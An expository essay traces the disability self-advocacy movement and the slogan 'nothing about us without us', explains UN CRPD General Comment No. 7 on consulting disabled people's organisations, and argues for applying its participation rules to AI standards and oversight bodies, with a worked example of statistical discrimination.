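# "Nothing about us without us" as a model for representing affected people in AI governance

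## The self-advocacy movement and its slogan

"Nothing about us without us" is a slogan of the disability rights movement. It means that nobody should decide a policy about a group unless members of that group take part. Self-advocacy is a narrower term for people with intellectual or developmental disabilities speaking and organising for themselves, usually in groups they run. Organised self-advocacy is somewhat older than the English slogan. Both grew out of resistance to proxies, meaning people or bodies that speak for a group without belonging to it, such as parents, doctors or companies. Whether the same principle suits the bodies that write technical rules for artificial intelligence (AI) and supervise its use depends partly on what the disability movements did and asked for.

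### Parents, professionals and the institution

Until the 1960s, people with intellectual disabilities (in Britain, "learning disabilities") had almost no organisations of their own. Professionals ran the services, and parents' associations campaigned for better ones. The main American association, then called the National Association for Retarded Children, published an early leaflet titled *We Speak for Them*. Gunnar Dybwad, a professor who worked with parents' groups and later with self-advocates, recalls the leaflet in an interview in *The Self-Advocacy Movement*, from the Minnesota Governor's Council on Developmental Disabilities. He thought the title was sincere because parents believed that nobody else was ready to speak for their children.

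They had some grounds for believing it. An Oregon state committee reported in 1968 that agencies sent parents from one office to the next, and that many people were trained to tell a family its child was disabled but hardly anyone could work with the child. The state did offer a place in an institution. *Away from the Public Gaze* (Ferguson, Ferguson and Brodsky, 2008), a history of the Fairview Training Center in Oregon, reports that American state institutions held almost 200,000 people with intellectual disabilities at their peak in 1969. Fairview took its first resident in 1908, had more than 2,700 residents in 1962, and closed in 2000.

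The sociologist Erving Goffman, in *Asylums* (1961), called such places "total institutions". Most people sleep, work and spend their free time in different places, with different people and under different authorities. In a total institution, a single authority runs all these activities on a timetable for a large group of people whom the staff treat alike. Goffman was thinking mainly of mental hospitals and prisons, but the 20 former Fairview residents whom Ferguson and colleagues interviewed described much the same arrangement.

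One man got up at 5:30 in the morning, worked a shift in the pantry, went to school, worked a second shift and went to bed at eight. Anyone who stayed in bed in the morning got a spanking. Staff housed men and women in separate cottages, did not allow dating, and moved residents between cottages without warning. Residents milked the cows, hauled ash from the boilers, mopped floors, and bathed and fed other residents. Most said they got no pay. Some who arrived later earned money, but the office kept it, and staff punched a card when those residents bought something at the canteen. Residents needed a pass to go into town and had to earn the privilege. Punishments included beatings with straps, confinement in a small room with a barred window, and pushing a 60- or 70-pound block up and down a corridor.

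Staff also decided who could leave. They met, read the resident's record and decided whether to release the person for a six-month trial. Some residents had to be sterilised before they could leave. One man refused to sign the papers until staff told him he would never get out otherwise. Another signed papers he could not read. The managers did not hide the practice. The superintendent's report for 1946 lists "rendered incapable of reproducing" among the ordinary steps between a resident's training and release.

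The sample was small, at twenty people, and included only those able to recount their lives. This excluded many residents with more severe disabilities, whose share of Fairview's population grew from the 1950s on. The people interviewed had good memories as well as bleak ones. They spoke well of school, and some had friendships from Fairview that had lasted forty years. Still, everyone the interviewers asked preferred living in the community.

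### From Swedish clubs to People First

Bengt Nirje, who directed the Swedish Association for Persons with Intellectual Disabilities, told Goode (1993) in *Bengt Nirje on Normalization* that he started his first club in 1965. The clubs brought together people with intellectual disabilities and college students, and Nirje expected the students to let the other members make their own decisions, even mistaken ones. Most parents and professionals at the time thought they had a duty to prevent such mistakes. Nirje replied that "to be allowed to be human means to be allowed to fail," and that people shielded from every failure never learn to make decisions.

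In the spring of 1969 the Swedish Parents' Association held a weekend course that gave 16 adults some of the first training in how to manage without parents. Nirje gave their IQs as 36 to 60 but insisted that the figures did not matter. They learned how to form a club, debate, reach decisions and chair a meeting. The man who chaired the last session still thought of organising as work for people who were not disabled. He said that if he were not disabled he would like to organise such things himself, for comrades at the institutional schools who needed help to win respect.

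Twenty club members held a national meeting in 1968 to discuss matters such as leisure, job training and wages in sheltered workshops. A larger meeting followed in 1970. Nirje recalled that "all hell broke loose" after that, with angry people saying that the members could not think and that someone had to stop them.

The idea reached Britain in 1972. The Minnesota council credits the charity Scope with the first British conference. Paul Williams, a helper and discussion leader there, instead credits the campaign group later known as Values Into Action, as does Shapland in *Speaking up for 50 years*. They are probably right. *Celebrating Self Advocacy Leaders* (Garnett and Walmsley, 2021) quotes a former long-stay hospital patient who attended the conference as saying that until that year patients could say things, "but not without being told to shut up."

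A conference in British Columbia followed in 1973. Visitors from Oregon were struck by how many people with disabilities discussed their concerns there, although advisers without disabilities seemed to do much of the talking. The Oregonians went home to plan their own. At a planning meeting one man, speaking of the label "mentally retarded", said "I want to be known as a person first!", and the group became People First. (The phrase was in the air: an Oregon governor's committee had written in 1968 that mentally handicapped people were "people first and handicapped secondly".)

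Valerie Schaaf, then in her early twenties, opened the first People First convention on the Oregon coast on October 12, 1974. Accounts of the attendance differ. A 2016 article by A. Turner, excerpted in Oregon State University's *Oregon's Disabled Community Histories*, gives it as more than 500 people from across Oregon. The Minnesota council gives it as nearly 600 from all over the United States, when the organisers had expected a few hundred. *People First* (Horton, 2020) reports that several of the founders came from Fairview. Linda Gheer, who lived there in the 1970s, told Horton that she had wanted to sleep late, eat when she was hungry and spend time with her friends.

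Britain already had councils that resembled self-advocacy groups, but they operated within the services their members might have wanted to criticise, and Shapland writes that staff, parents and carers made the decisions. A 1980 survey found that 123 adult training centres, about a third of those in England and Wales, had or had once had a council of the people who attended. Gary Bourlet belonged to a six-person forum of this period under Mencap, a large learning disability charity. "Power belonged to parents and carers," he told Garnett and Walmsley. In 1984 he went with an English delegation to an international self-advocacy conference in Tacoma, Washington, and on his return co-founded People First London and Thames. He then toured day centres, where staff would tell his colleague John Hersov that people at their own centres could never do what Bourlet's group did.

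London hosted the next international conference in 1988. The English movement kept growing after that, but it was short of money, some day centre and social services staff came to regard its members as troublemakers, and rivalries between groups wrecked a plan for a national People First body. A government white paper in 2001 led to a national forum, but the government withdrew the forum's funding in 2017. Much of this history rests on participants' memories, because nobody had recorded it beyond the stories of individuals and some groups (Walmsley, Davies and Garratt, 2022, *50 Years of speaking up in England*).

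### What self-advocates asked for

The fullest statement of aims comes from a committee led by Barb Goode of Canada at Inclusion International, a worldwide federation. *The Goals of Self-Advocacy*, from the Minnesota Governor's Council on Developmental Disabilities, reprints it. The committee wanted people with intellectual disabilities, not "doctors or parents", to decide where and how they lived, to take risks, and to choose whom to ask for help. It rejected labels and declared that "we must close down every institution". Local groups added practical demands, including real pay, ordinary jobs, inclusive schools and laws against abuse in group homes.

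Institutions did mostly close, at least in the United States, where fewer than 40,000 people remained in state institutions by 2006. Self-advocates deserve only part of the credit, since the numbers began to fall before the first People First convention, and Ferguson and colleagues attribute the decline to a combination of advocacy, litigation and cost. At Fairview, the pressure included a class action over the safety of residents who injured themselves, described in Disability Rights Oregon's *Decades-Long Fight to Close Fairview*, and then a civil rights case brought by the US Department of Justice.

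The committee also claimed a duty towards people with higher support needs who "cannot speak for themselves", saying that others should help them so that their decisions "can be understood and respected". Some parents dispute that self-advocates can speak for such people. Self-advocates who could speak also expected to need help. Most groups relied on advisers without intellectual disabilities, whose rule was to support and not control. A training film from the movement tells advisers to back off as soon as a group can manage, and to let it make mistakes they could have prevented. The film also discusses whether a new group should operate under a parents' association or a service provider. This arrangement provides office space, supplies and political contacts, but it also creates conflicts of interest and a risk of tokenism, so the film advises groups to work towards independence.

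Blind Americans had made a similar distinction a generation earlier. When Jacobus tenBroek founded the National Federation of the Blind in 1940, the word "of" in its name, rather than "for", expressed his conviction that blind people could run their own organisation. The same two words now distinguish organisations *of* disabled people, which disabled people lead and govern, from organisations *for* disabled people, which serve them or argue on their behalf but are not under their control.

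### Where the slogan came from

The slogan began outside the self-advocacy movement, and its oldest form comes from Polish constitutional history. A law of 1505, *Nihil novi* ("nothing new"), barred new laws without the consent of the Sejm, the Polish parliament. Poles later summed up the idea as *Nic o nas bez nas*, "nothing about us without us". The original "us" was narrow, and CCRW, a Canadian disability employment organisation, describes the law as a victory for the nobles. Czechs used a bitter variant, "about us, without us", for the Munich Agreement of 1938, in which other powers gave part of Czechoslovakia to Germany without Czechoslovakia taking part in the talks.

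The phrase's route into disability politics is less certain. In *Nothing About Us Without Us* (1998), the American activist James Charlton writes that he learned it in 1993 from two South African activists, Michael Masutha and William Rowland, who used it separately. Both were leaders of Disabled People South Africa and had picked up the phrase from an Eastern European, whom Charlton does not name, at an international conference on disability rights. Rowland's own *Nothing About Us Without Us* (2004) places the slogan's adoption among his memories of the struggle against apartheid but gives no date for it.

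Rowland's organisation was very different from a Swedish club. According to Rowland, three people became disabled for every one who died in the liberation struggle, and many of the organisation's leaders were among those disabled. At its peak the movement had perhaps 10,000 to 12,000 activists. One Friday afternoon they blocked rush-hour traffic in Durban for 45 minutes to protest against the government's handling of disability grants. They held that disability was a matter of human rights and development. They also believed that doctors and social workers should not run their lives, a view that members of People First would have shared.

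Charlton made the slogan the title of his book, which draws on interviews with more than fifty activists in ten countries. He attributed the slogan's force to "control and voice". He also acknowledged that people with mental and cognitive disabilities are largely absent from the book, although by his reckoning they make up the largest category of disabled people.

The slogan came from the wider disability movement, and the Minnesota council describes self-advocacy groups as both inside that movement and apart from it. Later accounts often merge the two. The Washington State Developmental Disabilities Council's *1960's The Roots of the People First Movement*, for example, describes self-advocates of the late 1960s and early 1970s as already sharing the message "Nothing about us without us", which does not fit what Charlton and Rowland report. The difference matters to anyone borrowing from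 this history because the slogan is a demand for a place in the decision, while self-advocates also needed the weekend course, the adviser who knew when to keep quiet, and a group of their own to go back to. The slogan also doesn't specify who "us" is or how much say is enough. A United Nations committee later tried to settle these questions, among others, in its General Comment No. 7.

### The bodies that make and enforce AI rules

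A standards body is an organisation whose committees write agreed technical rules for products or processes. A standard for an AI system might specify how to test it for errors, or what records its maker has to keep. Following a standard is usually voluntary, but some standards carry legal weight. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the request of the European Commission, the European Union's executive, to support a particular law. If a product follows it, the authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Committee members can therefore decide much of what a broadly worded law means in practice.

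An oversight body is a public body that enforces AI rules, monitors whether companies and agencies comply with them, or advises those who do this work.

These bodies might hear from AI users and from people subject to AI. "Affected people" covers both groups. AI users operate an AI system themselves. People subject to AI are those about whom a system makes or informs a decision, whether or not they use it. When an employer ranks job applications with an AI system, the recruiter is the user and the applicants are subject to it. A disabled person is likewise subject to AI when a public agency uses a scoring program to help set their care hours, and they may not know the program exists. One person can be both a user and subject to AI.

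## The rules the United Nations disability committee drew from the slogan

The United Nations adopted the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in December 2006, and it took effect in May 2008. By June 2026, 192 countries and the European Union had ratified it, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for full realization of rights of persons with disabilities* (2026).

*Participation Without Authority?* (Swarna Latha R, 2026) says the Convention turned "nothing about us without us" into a legal obligation. The main provision, article 4(3), requires governments to "closely consult with and actively involve" disabled people "through their representative organizations" when developing or carrying out laws and policies under the Convention, or making other decisions on issues relating to disabled people. Article 33(3) adds a right to take part in monitoring whether a country complies.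 According to a United Nations legal introduction to the Convention, no other core human rights treaty goes as far on participation.

Neither article defines a representative organisation or explains how much say counts as close consultation. The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (CRPD Committee), the panel of experts that monitors the Convention, addressed both questions in its *General comment No. 7 (2018) on the participation of persons with disabilities*.

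### Legal force

A general comment is a treaty committee's published interpretation of the treaty it monitors. Governments do not ratify it, and it does not bind them. The European Network on Independent Living, an association of disabled people's groups, nevertheless calls the CRPD Committee's general comments "highly authoritative interpretations" in *The purpose and use of UN treaty body general comments*. The legal scholar Kanetake calls such texts "formally non-binding" but points out that committees issue them expecting to change human rights practice inside each country. The Committee worded most of its rules as things states "should" do and used stronger language in only a few places, such as the "duty" to report back after a consultation.

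The Convention binds states, and the Committee reads the duty to consult as covering every level and branch of government. Private standards bodies are not parties to the Convention, and the Committee addresses private bodies only by telling states how to deal with them. It says states should stop service providers and other third parties from interfering with consultation (paragraph 51), and should ask civil society organisations to involve disabled people's organisations in their own work (paragraph 14). States should also ensure close consultation when they develop or adopt international accessibility standards, such as those for information technology (paragraph 77).

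This leaves a gap when private committees write rules for a public authority, as they do with harmonised standards. One can reasonably argue that the authority still owes the consultation, especially as the European Union is itself a party to the Convention, but the Committee did not say so. Most standards bodies that adopted these rules would do so by choice, so General Comment No. 7 is more useful to them as a design than as law.

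### Who may speak for disabled people

Under paragraph 11, an organisation of disabled people is one that disabled people lead, direct and govern, and a "clear majority" of its members should be disabled. The Committee also lists typical features of such organisations. They exist mainly to defend disabled people's rights, they employ disabled people or appoint them as representatives, and they are independent of public authorities and usually of political parties. They may represent people with one type of impairment or with any, and work in one town or worldwide.

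Paragraph 12 lists six types of organisation: umbrella organisations, whose members are other organisations; cross-disability organisations, which bring together people with different impairments; self-advocacy organisations; organisations of women and girls; organisations and informal initiatives of children and young people; and, on certain conditions, family organisations. Self-advocacy organisations are often loose or local networks, which the Committee associates especially with people with intellectual disabilities. It considers their creation, with "sometimes extensive" support, fundamental to political participation. It also observes that many countries refuse them legal status because the law denies their members legal capacity, the power to make legally recognised decisions.

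The Committee said that each level of decision-making should ideally have only one or two umbrella organisations, which should accept all organisations of disabled people as members. Umbrella organisations may speak only for their member organisations, not for individuals, and only on matters of common interest that the members have decided together. Their existence must not prevent anyone else from taking part in a consultation.

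Some autistic people expected the definition to exclude them anyway. The CRPD Committee's *Summary record (partial) of the 397th meeting* (2018) covers an August debate on a draft. Mr Kofmel of Autistic Minority International told the Committee that autistic people organise informally, mainly through social media, so their groups would not count as representative organisations. He said that umbrella bodies preferred to work with parents and autism charities. He also objected to the Committee's praise for how governments had negotiated the Convention, saying that no autistic person had taken part. According to an earlier draft, the CRPD Committee's *General comment on article 4.3 and 33.3 of the convention* (2018), the group that wrote the treaty included 12 disability representatives.

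Mr Langvad, who chaired the drafting group, answered that the newest version already dealt with most of the points speakers had raised, and that the Committee had a word limit. His reply was thin by the standard the Committee was about to set for governments, although he gave it at a hearing, before the final decision. The adopted text partly meets the complaint. It says authorities should not require groups to register before joining broad consultations (paragraph 44), and it lists autistic people among those consultation must reach (paragraph 50). It is unclear whether an unregistered network could also nominate somebody to a committee.

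Other speakers at the same meeting had more success. Two objected that the draft's references to lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender disabled people were in brackets, which suggested that the Committee might drop them. The adopted text refers to sexual orientation and gender identity in several places, without brackets.

Paragraphs 13 and 14 explain that organisations *for* disabled people rank lower because they may put their own purposes as private bodies ahead of disabled people's rights. A charity that runs group homes, for example, has staff, buildings and contracts to think about when a government asks whether group homes should close. In a blunter draft from March 2018, the CRPD Committee warned that such organisations could end up "advocating for their own gain".

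Organisations with a lower rank still have a role. Article 33(3) gives all of civil society a part in monitoring, and service providers and research institutes can give evidence. But states should put the views of disabled people's own organisations first, and under paragraph 57 civil society organisations in general cannot stand in for them. In response, ENIL promised to review whether its member organisations were user-led or worked in line with the Convention. It also planned to cite the general comment whenever an authority defended a bad decision by saying that it had consulted disabled people.

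The Committee accepted that representatives of disabled people's organisations can have conflicts of interest, and in paragraph 52 it calls for a way to expose such conflicts among them and among other parties.

### What public bodies owe them

Under paragraph 15, states should treat consultation as mandatory before approving any law, regulation or policy, whether or not it is specifically about disability. Consultation should start early and contribute to the final product, so a ministry that invited comments only after finishing a text would have trouble meeting this rule.

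Under paragraph 19, if a public authority claims that a measure does not concern disabled people, the burden of proof is on the authority. Suppose a transport ministry plans to close railway ticket offices and sees no need to consult disabled people, because the closures affect every passenger. If a disabled people's organisation objects, the ministry has to prove that the closures would not have "a disproportionate effect" on disabled people. This is probably the most demanding rule in the document, since an authority that has not consulted disabled people will often lack the evidence. The rule was not in the sections on scope in the March 2018 draft.

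The Committee did not reconcile the rule in paragraph 19 with paragraph 18, which requires consultation on any measure that "may directly or indirectly impact" disabled people's rights, including general laws and the public budget. A tax that falls equally on everyone, for example, would seem to require consultation under paragraph 18 but not under paragraph 19.

Paragraph 23 covers what authorities do after a consultation. They should give "due consideration and priority" to the views of disabled people's organisations. They also have a duty to tell those organisations the outcome and to explain, in a form they can understand, how the authority considered their views and why. The Committee strengthened the wording of its March draft by replacing "weight" with "priority", but it also narrowed it by limiting priority to issues "directly related" to disabled people. Its examples of direct issues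 include disability pensions, personal assistance and accessibility requirements, while its examples of indirect issues include general policies on health, education and employment. Most rules about AI would be indirect issues, so authorities making them would have to consult disabled people's organisations and give reasons, but perhaps not give priority to their views.

Much of the general comment deals with practical help. Under paragraph 46, people with intellectual or sensory impairments should have meeting assistants and support persons, sign language interpreters, captions, and documents in plain language or Easy Read (short sentences, usually with pictures). The state should also pay for transport and other costs of attending meetings and technical briefings. Timetables should be realistic, because organisations of disabled people often depend on volunteers (paragraph 47). These organisations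 should also receive budgets and statistics well before the meeting (paragraph 84).

These provisions bring to public meetings the kind of support that self-advocates had relied on in their own groups, but they do not cover everything. Kofmel told the Committee that arrangements made for other disabled people could cause sensory overload for autistic people, and that some found the Convention's conferences "nearly unbearable". He also said that disabled people who did this work risked losing their benefits, because officials took it as evidence that they could hold a job. The adopted text contains no rule against withdrawing benefits for this reason.

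Under paragraph 53, states should give organisations of disabled people places on standing committees and temporary task forces, with the right to nominate "working members". Without that right, the officials who run these bodies could choose disabled people who happened to agree with them. The Committee did not say how many seats to provide or whether the members should have a vote. It did want somebody at each consultation to follow up on attendance and notice which groups were missing (paragraph 54).

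In paragraph 61, the committee says that funds should go directly to organisations of disabled people. The funding should include lasting support for running costs as well as project grants, and the organisations should remain free to decide what they campaign for. Self-advocacy groups without legal status should also be eligible. Paragraph 63 adds that the funding should pass through a legally recognised mechanism such as a trust fund. Such an arrangement might have made it harder to close the English national forum of people with learning disabilities, which lost its government funding in 2017.

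In paragraph 28, the Committee also says that governments may not restrict participation on budgetary grounds. Article 4(2) of the Convention lets countries achieve economic, social and cultural rights gradually, as their resources allow, but the Committee classes participation as a civil and political right, which applies immediately.

The Committee returned to funding for small groups in General Comment No. 11, on political and public life, adopted on 27 August 2026, which suggests that these groups still had trouble getting money. Schőnviszky (2026) explains in *UN CRPD Committee Adopts General Comment No. 11* that funding schemes must not put self-advocacy groups or small grassroots organisations at a disadvantage because of their size or administrative capacity. The Committee also warned that heavy registration and reporting requirements can weaken an organisation's ability to represent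 people. A scheme that demanded audited accounts and a long application form might satisfy the 2018 text but fail this one. The International Disability Alliance welcomes the increased emphasis on resources in *The CRPD Committee made major progress on political participation*.

The last part of the design is enforcement. Independent bodies such as an ombudsperson or a parliamentary commission should monitor compliance, with power to investigate, and disabled people's organisations should be able to go to court (paragraph 65). Paragraph 66 suggests that a court or other authority could suspend the procedure, send it back to an earlier stage, delay the decision until proper consultation has taken place, or quash the decision in whole or in part. Some courts have ordered remedies like these.

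All of this depends on national law, and much of the world has not yet put it into practice. In 2018 the Committee wrote of "an important gap" between the two articles and what states did. UN Geneva's *Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Commemorates the Twentieth Anniversary* (2026) reports that the United Nations Deputy High Commissioner for Human Rights still described implementation as the central challenge. Individuals can complain to the Committee only if their country has ratified a separate Optional Protocol, and a sizeable minority of countries have not.

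### Eight tests

Without the references to disability, the rules become eight tests that anyone could apply to a ministry, a regulator or a standards committee. In these tests, "the group" means the people the body's decisions concern.

| Test | Question | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Control | Do members of the group lead and govern the organisations that speak for it, and make up a clear majority of their members? | 11, 12 |
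| 2. Timing | Does the body consult those organisations before it approves anything, and early enough to change the draft? | 15 |
| 3. Burden of proof | If the body does not consult, does it have to prove that the measure will not affect the group disproportionately? | 19 |
| 4. Priority and reasons | Does the body put these organisations' views ahead of those of proxies, and explain in writing what it did with them? | 13, 14, 23 |
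| 5. Support | Does the body pay expenses and provide the help and accessible documents that people need to take part? | 45, 46 |
| 6. Seats | Do the organisations choose their own members of the committees that do the work? | 53 |
| 7. Funding | Do the organisations have lasting money that does not depend on what they say? | 61 to 64 |
| 8. Remedy | Can somebody independent halt or overturn a decision if the body breaks these rules? | 65, 66 |

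The table differs from the Committee's rules in two small ways. The explanation must be in writing, because that is much easier to check, whereas the Committee asked only for an understandable format. "Proxies" replaces organisations *for* disabled people, so that the fourth test also covers companies that speak for their customers.

An outsider could check most of the tests using documents such as a body's nomination rules, its expenses policy and the dates of its drafts. Priority is harder to verify, because a body can reply courteously to every comment and change nothing. The Committee suggested that states and disabled people's organisations develop indicators of good participation together. One of its examples was the number of representatives who take part in a decision-making process (paragraph 94), but that number could be high even in a body that ignored all of them.

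The tests also depend on one another. Self-advocates who have a seat but no support person or travel money may not be able to take part. A body that fully funds their participation but is accountable to nobody can withdraw the funding.

### What the text leaves open

The Committee gave little guidance on what to do when disabled people's organisations disagree. It preferred a "single, united and diverse" coalition in each country (paragraph 57), but an umbrella organisation may say only what its members have decided together, so it cannot speak on questions that divide them. The Committee also asked for a sincere effort to reach agreement, but only on procedures (paragraph 47). It set no voting rule and no rule giving more weight to the people a measure affects most. An authority facing two organisations with opposite views can therefore choose the one it already agrees with and truthfully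 say that it consulted. The duty to give reasons makes this more awkward but does not prevent it. ENIL sensibly concludes that no organisation should claim to represent all disabled people.

Nobody has the job of certifying organisations either. The test in paragraph 11 is clear enough on leadership and membership, but the Committee did not specify who should apply it or what should happen when an organisation's claim is doubtful. This could matter for the parents' organisations that Kofmel complains employ "a few token autistic persons". They would probably fail the test on membership, but only if someone applied it.

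The Committee also leaves unclear how close priority comes to a veto. In paragraph 14 it compares disabled people's organisations with other civil society organisations, so priority there means that their views come before those of a charity or service provider. Paragraph 23 contains no such comparison, so priority there could also mean that their views come before cost or administrative convenience, which would be a far stronger rule. Paragraph 17 supports the stronger reading, since it extends the duty to "partnerships, delegated power and citizen control".

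The rest of the text supports the weaker reading. Under paragraph 48, states should take the results of a consultation into account and reflect them in the decision "by duly informing participants of the outcome". An authority can inform people that it has rejected their advice. The remedies in paragraph 66 are for breaches of articles 4(3) and 33(3), which oblige governments to consult and involve people but not to agree with them. A court could quash a decision because the ministry consulted people too late or not at all. But if the ministry consulted them in time, paid their fares, read their answers and gave its reasons, nothing in General Comment No. 7 clearly entitles the court to intervene because the ministry did the opposite of what they advised.

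## The case for applying the rules to AI bodies

General Comment No. 7 puts no duty on private standards bodies, and affected people who are not disabled have no comparable treaty. Anyone who wants AI bodies to pass the eight tests therefore has to persuade them, as disability organisations have been trying to do.

The European Disability Forum, an umbrella organisation, says in *What EDF achieved in Artificial Intelligence (AI) policy in 2025* that it spent the year promoting "meaningful involvement of persons with disabilities in all decisions on new technologies". Kulkarni and Wallach (2025), in *AI for All Abilities*, a brief for the G20, ask for disabled people and their organisations to take part in AI governance and standard-setting at every level, with dedicated funding. Anex-Ries and Aboulafia (2025), in *Recommendations for Policymakers and Public Administrators to Advance Responsible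 AI Governance Practices*, want public agencies to deal directly with disabled people from the planning of an AI system through to its use. Mankoff and colleagues (2024), writing in *AI Must Be Anti-Ableist and Accessible* on behalf of "those of us who are, or who will become, disabled", think the most important step is to change who "builds, regulates, and deploys" AI.

Some people on this side of the debate expect less from rules. *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025), a response to a US government request for comments, calls regulation necessary but predicts that it will be the least effective remedy because legislation moves more slowly than AI. It puts more emphasis on research and on getting disabled people into jobs building AI at companies. If that is right, giving disabled people jobs at AI developers may help more than giving them seats on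 standards committees.

All of these demands are for disabled people. Whether job applicants or chatbot users are owed the same depends on the four arguments behind the demands.

### Affected people know about failures that others miss

1. Some failures of AI systems are hard to notice, or even imagine, for anyone they do not happen to.
2. A body that writes or enforces rules can only guard against failures it knows about.
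3. So it should hear from affected people before it settles the rules.

There are many examples of how technology can fail disabled people. Kulkarni and Wallach describe a Swiss insurer's face analysis system that badly misjudged the ages of people with Down syndrome, estimating that some adults were under five. Mankoff and colleagues mention sensors that do not recognise wheelchair activity as exercise, and a person who had to enter false data because an app refused their combination of height, weight and age. A self-driving car might fail to detect a wheelchair user who pushes herself backwards with her feet.

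One disabled person will not know all the ways AI affects disabled people. Anex-Ries and Aboulafia point out that an audio-processing tool poses different risks to people with speech differences than to deaf people, so a committee with a deaf member could still miss the risks to people who stammer.

Jutta Treviranus, who founded the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto and chaired the committee behind Canada's AI accessibility standard, argues in This is HCD's *The Human Starburst* that people with experience of disability should help to frame the problem, instead of commenting on it afterwards. Kave Noori, the European Disability Forum's AI policy officer, told members of the European Parliament that some governments use AI to screen disabled people who ask for support. He cited reports of social workers timing how long a person spent in the bathroom to decide how many minutes of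 daily help that person should get. Someone who needs that help would be more likely to question counting the minutes at all than an engineer, who might ask how accurately a system predicts them.

The argument is weaker for people subject to AI than for AI users, because people subject to AI often see only the result. Derek Mobley, who has anxiety and depression, says AI hiring tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He needed a lawsuit to find out what had caused the rejections. A US federal court has let the case proceed. In other cases, it took an experiment to find the failure. In 2024, Glazko and colleagues gave ChatGPT two versions of the same résumé, one of which also listed a leadership award, a scholarship and a presentation connected with disability. ChatGPT usually favored the version without them, a pattern no single applicant could have discovered.

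This argument is not specific to disability. A warehouse worker knows what a productivity tracker fails to count, and a tenant knows which question on a screening form has no truthful answer. But the argument only supports consulting people early and giving them the help they need to take part. A standards body could satisfy it by paying good testers, without changing who makes the decisions.

### Vendors, deployers and experts have interests of their own

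1. The companies that sell AI, the agencies that deploy it and the experts who study it all stand to gain or lose from the rules.
2. Their gain sometimes comes at the expense of affected people.
3. Someone with a conflicting interest is an unreliable proxy.
4. So AI bodies should put affected people's own organisations ahead of these proxies, and let those organisations choose who represents them.

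The CRPD Committee's reasoning about service providers such as group homes also applies to software providers. In a discussion paper on AI, the British Deaf Association, which represents users of British Sign Language, says technology companies often approach it hoping to profit from a language and a community they barely understand. Many are applying for public money, and the association says government too often grants it in private, without any input from deaf people. The Irish Examiner's *Disabled community fear AI will be used to cut costs* reports that disabled people's organisations in Ireland told a parliamentary committee they feared AI would be used to cut costs and replace human support.

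Experts are a less obvious case because most of them are not selling anything, but they have grants and careers to think about and their own idea of what is interesting. *Deaf in AI* (De Meulder, 2025) cites a review by Desai and colleagues of 101 papers on sign language AI, which found that the field mostly worked on what hearing researchers considered urgent and made the choices those researchers found convenient. De Meulder, who is deaf, adds that "co-creation" with deaf people often looks like a way to win funding, and that funders still back many such projects without a deaf principal investigator.

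Organisations of disabled people also have interests and sponsors. Venade (2025) wrote *Sign Language in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, the European Union of the Deaf's report on AI, with a fellowship from Signly, a company that sells sign language translation for websites. The report discloses the fellowship, as the CRPD Committee would want. The argument is a good reason not to let a vendor speak for deaf people, but a weaker one for letting a deaf organisation settle questions in which other people also have a stake, such as how much a court should spend.

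The premises apply just as well outside disability. For example, a bank that scores borrowers is a poor spokesman for them. The conclusion is harder to apply, because it assumes that affected people have an organisation to put first, as disabled people do after decades of building theirs.

### Being decided for is itself a wrong

1. Adults have a right to take part in decisions that shape their own lives.
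2. Rules for AI now help to determine who gets care, a job or a hearing in their own language.
3. So a body that makes such rules without the people concerned wrongs them, even if the rules are good.

Mankoff and colleagues write that "Nothing about us without us" is "how a just society works". The British Deaf Association expects everyone in the field to accept deaf signers as "primary, non-tokenistic decision-makers" on matters of their language, and says that this is central to their identity. In *The Limits of Representation*, Duell-Piening (2026) reads the Convention as claiming both that disabled people collectively should help shape the rules on data about disability and that each disabled person should be free to keep such data private. Nirje's remark about being allowed to fail is also relevant.

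If experts turned out to write better rules on their own, the other arguments would be much weaker, but this one would not. However, its first premise is too broad. People live with electrical safety standards they had no part in writing, and hardly anyone feels wronged by them.

Disabled people's case differs mostly because of their history. Staff at places like Fairview ran residents' lives on the ground that residents were unfit to decide for themselves. A committee that leaves disabled people out today repeats that judgement, whatever its members intend. Other groups, including Indigenous peoples and many prisoners, have suffered something similar and could make the same argument, but the average chatbot user could not. Someone whose benefits depend on an AI system has a strong claim to be given reasons for a decision and to appeal it, but that claim concerns their own case and does not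 obviously entitle them to a seat on the committee. Of the four arguments, the one from history relies most on something particular to disability.

### Statistical discrimination hides small groups

Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) defines statistical discrimination as the harm that statistical reasoning does to people far from the average in the data. This harm can persist even when a group is represented in the right proportion, unlike ordinary data bias, in which a group is missing or under-represented.

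Suppose a benefits office trains an AI system to detect fraudulent phone calls, using records of 100,000 callers. Fraudsters tend to pause before answering questions. So do many people with speech impairments, who make up 1% of the callers and are all honest. Every caller who does not pause is honest too.

| | Callers | Pause, honest | Pause, fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with speech impairments | 1,000 | 800 | 0 |
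| Everyone else | 99,000 | 100 | 1,900 |

If the system can only detect whether a caller pauses, it has two sensible options. It can flag everyone who pauses, which wrongly accuses 900 honest people, or it can flag nobody, which misses 1,900 fraudsters. Training normally minimizes errors, so the system learns to flag everyone who pauses. It then classifies 99.1% of all callers correctly but misclassifies 80% of people with speech impairments.

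More data of the same kind will not help. With a million callers in the same proportions, the choice is between 9,000 errors and 19,000, so the system learns the same rule.

Collecting more than the small group's share of records does eventually change the result. Once each of those callers counts for more than 2.25 ordinary callers, flagging everyone who pauses produces more weighted errors than flagging nobody (the two are equal at 2.25, where 100 + 800 × 2.25 = 1,900). The system then flags nobody, and the office catches no fraud. How much weight to give one group's errors is a question of fairness that nobody can settle from the data.

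A better solution is to give the system information that distinguishes one kind of pause from the other. Accessibility Standards Canada slightly overstates the problem when it says proportional representation "cannot" address statistical discrimination, because a flexible system can learn an exception if the records contain the distinguishing information and enough examples of it.

For many disabled people, AI systems have too few examples to learn from. One caller stammers, another has had a stroke and a third types into a device that speaks for them, and each pauses differently. Duell-Piening quotes a 2019 warning from Guo and colleagues that even if a system's data include disabled people, "they may be overlooked as outliers by current AI techniques". AI has improved greatly since 2019, but a group of only four people still provides few examples.

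Treviranus describes the difficulty as a "human starburst" in University Affairs' *The tyranny of the average*. For decades she has asked people what they need to thrive and participate fully. When she plots the answers, 80% of the points fall in the central 20% of the space, and the other 20% are scattered over the remaining 80%. People at the edge are far from both the centre and one another, so they have no average of their own that a system could learn. She collected the answers herself from people she met, so the plot is more an illustration than a measurement.

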